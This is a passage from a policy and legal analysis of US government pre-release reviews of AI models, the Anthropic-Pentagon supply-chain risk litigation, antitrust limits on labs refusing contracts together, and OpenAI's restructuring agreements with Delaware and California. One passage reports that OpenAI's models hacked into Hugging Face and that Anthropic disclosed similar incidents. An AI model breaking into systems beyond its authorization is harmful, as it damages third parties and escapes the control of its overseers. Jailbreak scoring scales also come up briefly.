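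Protect Democracy's filing collects what reporters learned from people briefed on the framework. The framework covers closed models (those whose developers don't publish the underlying files) with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, though it apparently doesn't define these terms clearly. During a 30-day review, officials from several parts of the administration would examine the model in a high-security environment that logs all access.

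The framework would reportedly also restrict employees' use of the company's own model during those 30 days. That could reduce the risk of theft, but it could also stop the lab's safety researchers from testing the model in the last month before launch, when they have the most reason to test it. A lab should ask for an exemption for these researchers.

Open models are exempt from testing, perhaps because officials don't want to burden American developers who compete with China's free models. The exemption is odd as a security measure, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall copies of an open one that people have already downloaded.

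Protect Democracy requested the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document, dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, even though the official had implied in August that the text was unclassified. Perhaps part of it is classified, such as the threshold. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. There was still no sign of a public version in early December.

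### A security check or a permit with secret terms

Supporters of the reviews can point to real danger. Forlini reported that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later disclosed three similar incidents involving its own models. A government that learns of a serious flaw in a model with hundreds of millions of users can't spend a year writing a regulation before it acts. The June controls ended once Anthropic had added safeguards, as one would expect if security was the reason for them. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

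*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that part of the June order is worth building on. It says a government benchmark that shows when a model has become dangerous is a stronger basis for reviewing models than anything in President Biden's 2023 order.

The arrangement has critics across the political spectrum. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and complains that officials reported no expert evaluation before they restricted Fable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had really created an involuntary approval regime. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but refuse the Democrats, or hold up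 one lab while approving a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, shares the smaller labs' fear that secrecy helps the big ones.

There is no public evidence that officials demanded anything unrelated to security in return for allowing the release of Fable, Mythos or GPT-5.6. The publicly known demands concerned safeguards, testing and early customers. OpenAI offered shares while it was dealing with the same administration, which raised suspicions but proved nothing. The security explanation therefore fits the events of the summer better.

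The critics are right, though, that if nobody outside the talks knows the criteria, the public won't be able to tell whether an official is holding up a model because of a jailbreak or a grudge. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. That could mean almost anything, including that the model won't help foreign hackers.

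Officials have good reason to keep test questions and jailbreak details secret. Labs could train models to pass published questions, and a public description of a jailbreak would help attackers. Neither reason applies to the rest of the procedure, such as who decides, how long it takes and how a lab can object. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" to keep the framework private, and the government hasn't publicly explained why it keeps these parts secret.

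### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded by the government in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also tests models before release, but it has no power to block a release. Labs give it access voluntarily. It has always said that it isn't a regulator and that its tests don't certify a model as safe. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. In 2025 the British government signed memoranda with both companies that cover work with the institute. The memoranda are public and, by their own terms, not legally binding, but the detailed arrangements for access are not public, so Britain is only somewhat more open than the United States.

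A lab risks much less by cooperating with the British institute, since bad results can embarrass the company but don't lead to a government order. The public also gets less protection, because the lab can ignore the results. The institute relies on labs' goodwill even for access to their models, and the press reported in spring 2024 that several labs still hadn't given it the early access that ministers had announced.

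Britain may have kept testing voluntary because it has less power over the labs, not because its officials are more restrained. Most leading labs are American, and a British ban would shut them out of one medium-sized market. Britain's testing institute also belongs to a science department, whereas its American counterpart, CAISI, belongs to the department that controls exports.

If a lab were in a dispute with Washington, the British institute could still offer a second expert opinion from a government with no stake in the dispute. The June order would have made this difficult because, read literally, it barred the institute's British staff from the model they had just helped to test. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that in August it was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Alder should therefore ask for a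 clause in its American agreement that lets it keep working with allied governments' testers.

### Terms to ask for

A lab should start by asking for one named agency to receive the model, run the tests and speak for the government. NIST describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact, but the June order has the NSA decide which models are covered, and Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews them. Anthropic dealt with at least four departments and offices, as well as the intelligence agencies, in the ten weeks before its models returned. An agreement signed only by CAISI's director wouldn't commit the officials who control exports, so Alder should ask for the signature of the commerce secretary, who oversees both.

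The agreement should also include written criteria for what a given result means, which officials can provide while keeping the test itself secret. Anthropic has started to draft a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that could serve as an example. The scale scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily someone could discover the technique. Alder should ask for a list of reasons officials may not use, such as the model's political opinions, the price it charges agencies or a dispute over another contract. An official could still act for one of those reasons and give a different one, but would then have to defend a false technical finding.

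A deadline has little effect unless the agreement specifies what happens when it passes. Alder should ask for the right to release on day 31 unless the agency has found in writing that the model fails a stated criterion. The 30 days should start when the agency confirms that it can use the model, and should include any period reserved for trusted partners. The agency could extend the deadline once, by two weeks, if it gives reasons.

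With a deadline, an understaffed agency might run out of time and miss something dangerous. Alder can reduce this risk by lending engineers to help with the tests. The deadline ends only the government's review, so Alder must still hold the model back if it isn't ready under Alder's own safety framework.

Limits on how officials use the results are particularly important when the lab supplies a model without safeguards. Such a model may do alarming things that the public version would refuse, so the agency should test the public version before using such a result to restrict it. Officials who negotiate contracts also shouldn't see the results, since they could use a bad score to push down the price. Alder can ask that any emergency action come with written reasons, but it won't get, and shouldn't want, a promise that the government will ignore an imminent danger.

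Protecting secrets matters to everyone, because anyone who stole a model without safeguards could immediately use it for attacks. The June order provides for "appropriate" confidentiality and security but leaves the details open. Alder could insist that testing take place on its own servers or in an agreed secure facility, and that the agency name everyone with access and report any breach within a day.

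A lab that shares information about software flaws has a further reason to write its own protections. GOLD EAGLE, the administration's clearinghouse for such flaws, relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from some liability when they share this information. According to Protect Democracy's filing, the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a stopgap bill passed by the Senate would extend it only to 11 December.

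Finally, a lab needs a way to contest a finding. It should be able to see the evidence, respond to it, and get a decision within days from someone who didn't make the finding. A small panel of outside experts with security clearances could do this. Because the June order gives labs no enforceable rights, the right to a review has to come from the agreement or from Congress. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model.

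### What these terms would have changed in June 2026

| Term | What happened | What the term would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Named agency | The government reported no expert evaluation before the order | CAISI would have assessed Amazon's report first |
| Written criteria | The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious the flaw was | If weaker models could do the same, as Anthropic says, the flaw would have scored low and a repair might have been enough |
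| Deadline for release | Anthropic's models were already out; OpenAI agreed to a limited launch with no public end date | Nothing for Anthropic, but OpenAI would have known the latest date for its full launch |
| Limits on the use of results | The finding came from Amazon, not from government tests | Nothing, unless the limits also covered reports from outsiders |
| Protection of secrets | Officials described the evidence to Anthropic verbally | Officials could have sent it in writing over a secure channel |
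| A way to contest a finding | Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, then negotiated for over two weeks | Experts could have reviewed the evidence over the weekend |

Written criteria and a quick review would have helped Anthropic most. Officials would have had to say which criterion Fable failed, and Anthropic could have started on the right repair that evening. The result might still have been the same, since officials might have known something about China that they couldn't share, and the government can't easily agree to give up its power to control exports.

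Anthropic's trouble began three days after the launch, so an agreement covering only pre-release testing wouldn't have helped it. Alder should make sure the criteria, the rules on evidence and the right to a review still apply while the model is on sale.

In return, Alder can offer officials engineers who can explain the results and a version of the model without safeguards. An export order can take a model off the market, but it doesn't provide either of these. Alder shouldn't withhold basic safety testing, but it can reasonably make extras such as computing power and dedicated research staff conditional on these terms.

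If officials refuse, Alder should let them test the model anyway, but it shouldn't assume a good result will protect it. It should also prepare for a sudden order to restrict access. Anthropic had to cut off its American customers because it couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones. A lab that has already verified its main business customers, and can switch off access for one group at a time, might be able to keep serving some of them.

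## Refusing, going to court and acting with other companies

If officials reject every protection a lab asks for in a contract or testing agreement, the lab has to accept their terms or refuse. Before refusing, it needs to know what the government can do to it, how much a court would help, and what it and its competitors may lawfully do together. Most of the evidence comes from the experience of Anthropic, which has been in court since March 2026 over the consequences of refusing the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause.

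### What the government can do to a lab that refuses

Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. The older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers national security systems, such as those that run weapons or intelligence work. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared that hostile powers would hide malicious code in equipment made by a global industry. The statute defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Before excluding a supplier, the defense secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and must tell Congress which other measures he considered.

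The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 law and is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product. According to Lawfare, exclusions under the 2018 law can reach all federal contracts, while section 3252 reaches only those of the Defense Department. A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, but an agency can act first if it finds an urgent security need. Anthropic had to bring two cases because challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, while challenges under section 3252 start in an ordinary trial court.

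The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to get Claude without limits on use, but it is unclear whether the Act allows this. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's usual terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the supplier doesn't provide. A lab could argue that its long-standing limits are among its usual terms, and that a model retrained to refuse less would be a new product. Commerce can direct a supplier to accept an order anyway, so these arguments might only gain the lab some time.

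Export controls are harder to challenge in court because the 2018 export control law exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary procedure for contesting unreasonable agency actions. A lab would mostly have to rely on constitutional claims.

Officials can also open an investigation. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI even though OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the investigation is weak evidence of retaliation against Anthropic and better evidence that a deal with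 one agency doesn't protect a lab from another.

The FTC doesn't have to prove a violation before it demands documents, but it needs a court order to enforce the demand. A court can refuse if the agency's motive is retaliation. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, on that ground. Before refusing anything, a lab should check that it has kept its published safety promises, because a broken promise would give the FTC a legitimate reason to investigate.

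### When punishment becomes unlawful

The government can choose its suppliers for almost any reason, but it can't use that choice to punish speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. When it acts only as a customer, for example by ending a contract, courts also weigh its interest in running its operations well. A supplier that loses a contract therefore has less protection than a company facing a fine.

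Under a related rule, the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, officials can't require a company to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a government contract, even though nobody has a right to the contract itself. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court distinguished between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that control speech outside the programme. Under that distinction, the Pentagon could insist that Alder supply a model without a particular limit on use, since this concerns the product it is buying, but it couldn't insist that Alder stop supporting an AI safety bill.

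*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerns pressure that officials apply through other companies. The NRA, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this would violate the NRA's freedom of speech. Officials may criticize an organization and urge others to avoid it, but they can't threaten them with legal penalties to silence it. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed by free speech groups in Anthropic's California case, also cites *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), in which an appeals court stopped an Illinois sheriff from pressing credit card companies to cut off a website.

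A favourable ruling doesn't guarantee compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that the NRA couldn't collect damages from Vullo, because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

### The California ruling

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She considered three government actions: President Trump's order that every agency stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and the formal designation under section 3252.

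Lin held that Anthropic's public arguments about surveillance and autonomous weapons were protected speech, even though they arose from a contract negotiation. She cited officials' statements as evidence of the motive for the punishment. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Emil Michael, who negotiated with the company for the Pentagon, wrote in the memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

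The government said it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin found that the government hadn't proved this. The limits on use had been in force for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice and no chance to answer. With that chance, the company could easily have corrected the memo's mistaken claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Michael finished the memo one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion.

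Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped the required safeguards. Hegseth didn't discuss any less intrusive measure in his letters to Congress, though the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while still negotiating with Anthropic. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors doing business with the company.

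Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from anyone it liked, so her ruling protected Anthropic against the additional punishment but couldn't make the Pentagon buy from it again.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in its systems created a national security risk, Bot Mutiny reports.

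The majority also rejected the free speech claim. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the exclusion followed from Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not from its speech. If the Pentagon considered a term essential, it could respond to a supplier that rejected it without punishing the supplier's opinions.

At the hearing in May, both judges had dwelt on how hard it is to predict what a model will do. Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This worry applies to every lab's models, and in California the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models of this kind. Anthropic differed from its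 competitors only in that the Pentagon no longer trusted it, and the two courts disagreed about whether that was enough.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had strongly criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented. According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to agree with the majority, so the summary is probably missing the word "not".

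| Question | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Which actions? | The designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's boycott | The exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Is open insistence on contract terms a supply-chain risk? | No, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | It can be, if the Pentagon reasonably fears the consequences |
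| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, officials showed no urgent need to skip notice | Yes, the Pentagon could act first on urgent security grounds |
| Result | Anthropic won | The exclusion stands |

### Which ruling is more convincing

The courts disagreed most sharply about the Pentagon's motive. The best support for the D.C. Circuit's view is the ultimatum Hegseth gave in private on 24 February, two days before Amodei refused in public. This suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing, whatever it had already said to journalists. But the government's lawyers weakened this account in California by saying the department feared Anthropic would secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took that as an admission that signing wouldn't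 have helped.

Lin's view fits the breadth of the punishment better. A dispute over military use explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the agency that oversees housing finance stopped using it too. It also doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

The finding of urgency is the weakest part of the D.C. Circuit's decision. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei the day after the designation. Replacing software takes time even when the danger is real, but officials who could wait six months for a replacement could probably have waited a week for Anthropic's reply.

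In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. However, section 4713 is worded more broadly than section 3252, so a court could reasonably reach a different answer under it. The Pentagon made that point in September, when it told the D.C. Circuit that the two exclusions were "distinct agency actions" (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

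The two rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both let a department stop buying from a lab. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using the lab's models in work on Pentagon systems. Neither ruling supports a boycott that extends to companies' unrelated business, and the government no longer defends one.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Catholic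 theologians, former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former national security officials support the request.

Full courts rarely rehear cases, but Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear Anthropic's. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. The request for rehearing was still pending when the article appeared on 20 November.

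In California, the government had already appealed a temporary injunction that Lin issued in March. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, agrees with Lin about retaliation, the two appeals courts will have reached different conclusions about much the same events, and the Supreme Court will have more reason to hear the dispute.

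The Pentagon's exclusion remains in force until a court changes that. A lab that refuses today should plan as if the D.C. Circuit's ruling will stand, even though it could be reversed.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent. It expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the dispute. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

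These were predictions by a company that needed to show serious harm, and the full measures lasted only 27 days before Lin's injunction suspended them. The D.C. Circuit considered the danger less serious. In April it declined to suspend the section 4713 exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war.

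The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company. It did protect Anthropic from the wider boycott, but the section 4713 exclusion stayed in force the whole time. Anthropic's growth therefore suggests that a successful lab can survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, though it can't show what a lasting boycott would have done.

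Anthropic still listed political backlash among the risks in its October share filing, and the harm to its business may grow. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it simpler to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on a military project.

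The timing of the rulings also affected the cost. Lin issued her injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the D.C. Circuit took more than six months. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude passed about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, so even a win there might have come after the department had finished switching.

Alder can use this experience to estimate its own losses. Suppose it earns $200 million a year from the Pentagon, $2 billion from defence contractors and $8 billion from everyone else. It expects to lose the whole Pentagon contract if it refuses. If a court quickly blocks any wider boycott, it might also lose a tenth of its contractor revenue, for a total of $400 million. If no court helps, it might lose half of its contractor revenue and 5 percent of the rest, for a total of $1.6 billion. With a 70 percent chance of a quick injunction, the expected loss is:

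0.7 × $400 million + 0.3 × $1.6 billion = $760 million

Only about a quarter of that comes from the contract itself. Alder would therefore reduce its risk more by reassuring contractors than by offering the Pentagon a discount. It could, for example, give them written proof of which products use its model and help them keep military work separate.

### How Mythos changed each side's fallback

On 7 April, less than two weeks after Lin's injunction, Anthropic announced that it would supply its new Mythos model for defending software. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. Ten days later Amodei held what Anthropic called productive talks with the White House. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to use Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was telling two courts at the time that it couldn't trust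 Anthropic.

The government's interest in Mythos improved Anthropic's fallback, because losing the Pentagon contract no longer had to mean losing every government customer. Officials' fallback got worse, because they wanted a product they couldn't yet get elsewhere. Lin treated the talks as further evidence that the fear of sabotage wasn't genuine.

But the Pentagon kept its exclusion, and the Commerce Department's export order in June covered Mythos as well. An unusually capable model gives officials both a reason to work with a lab and a security argument for controlling it. A lab shouldn't refuse terms on the assumption that its next model will win officials over. It may have no such model ready, or a competitor may release a similar one first.

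### How competitors affected the refusal

Because other labs were willing to sell to the Pentagon, it could punish Anthropic without much harm to itself. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, other suppliers followed that spring, and each agreement made Claude easier to replace.

Four days after Anthropic sued, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In California, 38 people who work on AI argued that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers, and Lin relied on their brief when she found that the punishment would chill speech. The employees had less effect on their own employers, and Google signed its classified agreement about six weeks after the first brief.

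Four trade associations also filed a brief in Washington. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that the Pentagon failed to follow the procedure in section 4713 and imposed heavy compliance costs on the rest of the industry. CCIA, one of the four, has kept criticizing the result since the September ruling. Because the argument concerns how the government treats any supplier, a company can support it without adopting Anthropic's limits. That makes this kind of brief the easiest form of joint action to organize, but it does little to stop the government from replacing the lab that refused.

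### What antitrust law allows

The most effective response would be for every leading lab to refuse the same term together. In the United States this would probably be illegal, or at least very risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a poor defence.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price until a client had chosen one of them. They argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that a profession can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. If labs agreed to keep certain models off the market for safety reasons, a court could reject their defense on the same grounds.

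About a hundred lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal boycott, even though the customer was a government and many people sympathized with the lawyers. Labs that jointly refused to assist mass surveillance would have a better case, because they wouldn't be asking for more money. They could cite *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), which protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops. But those boycotters were mostly customers seeking equal treatment, and a court might treat rival sellers differently.

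Antitrust law still lets labs lobby together for a law or regulation, even one that would hurt their competitors, and file joint briefs in court. Some judges give less protection to joint lobbying when the government is acting as a buyer, so a campaign for a general procurement rule is safer than joint talks over one contract. Labs can also develop technical standards together through an open process based on expert evidence. The 2015 law on sharing information about software flaws exempts such sharing from antitrust law, but it may soon expire.

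Each lab can also refuse a contract on its own, even if it knows that others are likely to refuse, but it should be careful how it announces this. Birch can say that it won't sell models for mass surveillance. If it makes that promise conditional on Alder promising the same, regulators could treat the statement as an invitation to collude.

Labs that are unsure can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. But the department would be judging a plan to resist its own government, and its approval wouldn't stop states or private companies from suing. Private plaintiffs could seek triple damages. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Labs could use it to coordinate safeguards with officials' help, but not to resist those officials. Even a defensible arrangement can bring an investigation, as carmakers found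 in 2019.

### A shared minimum position

Within these rules, labs could still agree on a minimum position that would help any of them that refused:

- A government that dislikes a supplier's terms should buy elsewhere, without barring other companies from dealing with that supplier.
- No agency should label a supplier a security risk without giving it the evidence and a chance to respond, except in a real emergency.
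- The Pentagon should publish its standard AI clause as a draft and let every supplier comment on it, as GSA did for civilian agencies.
- An independent standards body should define terms such as "human control" and set tests for how reliably a model can identify a target.

A lab that accepts "any lawful use" could sign all four. OpenAI has already opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, so its stated views are close to the first two. The labs could still compete on price and set different limits.

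The position should not include a promise to refuse contracts that another lab has lost. That promise would have helped Anthropic most in February, because it would have left the Pentagon without a replacement, but it is also the most likely to break the law. Each lab can still decide privately, for its own reasons, what it would do if such a contract became available. Its board should record the decision before any competitor gets into trouble, so that nobody can later portray it as part of an agreement.

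The shared position would work better if it committed the labs to a specific action. For example, they could authorize a trade association in advance to file a brief within a week whenever the government goes beyond ending a supplier's contract and punishes the company. A general statement of principle would be easier to sign, but the labs could also ignore it much more easily once officials had offered one of them a contract.

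### Refusing publicly or leaving quietly

A lab that won't accept a term can decline to renew the contract, help the customer move to another supplier and say little about the dispute in public. Even Thayer, who filed a brief against Anthropic, considers this legitimate.

A quiet exit is better when the customer wants something the lab doesn't sell and is willing to let the lab leave. Suppose a military office wants a model that runs on a drone, and Alder thinks its model makes too many mistakes for that. Alder can explain this in a private letter and recommend that the office test any alternative for the same mistakes. A public fight would cost both sides money and might push officials into defending a bad idea. Alder should also prefer a quiet exit if a few weeks of boycott by government contractors could ruin it.

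But leaving quietly requires the government's cooperation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, and Hegseth threatened the designation anyway. Anthropic might have left more easily if it had withdrawn in autumn 2025, before Hegseth made the clause a general policy, though nobody can know.

Public refusal is the better choice when officials threaten penalties that go beyond the contract, or when the public has no other way to learn about a use that could harm it. Silence would leave other labs to face the same demand without knowing anyone had resisted. It could also weaken the lab's legal position. Retaliation law protects speech, and the D.C. Circuit did not treat refusing a contract term as speech, so a lab that has never publicly explained its limits has little speech for a court to protect.

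Speaking out can also make the punishment worse, as Michael's memo suggests, so a lab should choose its words carefully. Lin's ruling relied partly on the contrast between officials' insults and Anthropic's polite emails. The government tried to use an angry internal message from Amodei, leaked to the press, and failed mainly because the leak came after the designation. Executives should write every message in such a dispute as if a judge will read it.

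Before the talks reach a deadline, Alder should send officials a signed technical account of what it can and can't do to a model after delivery. Anthropic put its fullest account into court declarations after the Pentagon had acted on an assumption that the account contradicted, and the government then complained that Anthropic should have sent the account to the department. Alder should also offer in writing to help with a replacement, warn its largest customers, and have its lawyers prepare filings for both courts. It should publish its reasons for each limit well before any official objects. If it first explains a limit after an ultimatum, officials can more easily accuse it of using publicity as a bargaining tactic.

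## Turning private promises into public rules, and keeping a record of deals

Even if a lab keeps its precautions in a negotiation, they may be protected only by a private promise. New officials can waive or forget that promise, and competitors can ignore it.

Suppose an AI lab, Alder, has promised the Commerce Department that it will report any serious jailbreak within 24 hours. Alder can publish the exact wording of the promise so that outsiders will notice if it stops reporting. But it can't credibly enforce the promise against itself, so a court, regulator or auditor needs the power to do that. Only a legislature or a regulator can impose the same duty on another lab, Birch.

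Safety frameworks have already gone most of the way from private promise to public rule. Anthropic published the first one in 2023, twenty companies promised governments similar measures at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and three American states have since passed laws that require them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, all of which ask developers to write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. CSIS also found that modest bills close to what companies already did became law, while more demanding ones failed. A lab can therefore shape the law through its own practice, but a law based on industry practice will have the same gaps.

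### OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to free its business from the nonprofit's oversight. State attorneys general supervise charities, so Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could have challenged the plan in court. OpenAI changed the plan under pressure from both. In October 2025 the two states agreed not to object to the new version, on conditions set out in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones are:

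- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the new for-profit company and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair must stay off the company's board.
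- The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.

California's memorandum is better drafted than most deals AI companies have made with Washington. Both sides signed it, and the state published it. It rules out oral side agreements and sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. It ends only if both sides consent in writing, so neither a new attorney general nor a new chief executive can drop it alone.

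Some of the terms are weaker than they look. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board may decide to give them up. The nonprofit must tell California 21 days before it consents to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no veto. OpenAI also promised to keep its headquarters in California, but its directors' legal duties override that promise if the two conflict.

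OpenAI's promise to stay in California is a mild example of a demand unrelated to the regulator's job. Attorney General Rob Bonta listed the promise among his successes in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025). A charity regulator can reasonably want to keep a charity's assets where it can supervise them, but his office's memorandum with OpenAI also mentions jobs and tax revenue, which have little to do with supervising charities.

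CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that important questions about the safeguards remained unanswered. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never been seen to impose its values on the business. Still, the attorneys general got a good deal more than OpenAI first proposed. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, points out that the original proposal gave the nonprofit no explicit role in safety.

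A year later, critics reported in the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) that OpenAI had met the requirement for a second independent director. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The critics call this the bare minimum, and they are right, but the agreement required no more, so a government that wants an independent board has to specify the number of independent directors in writing.

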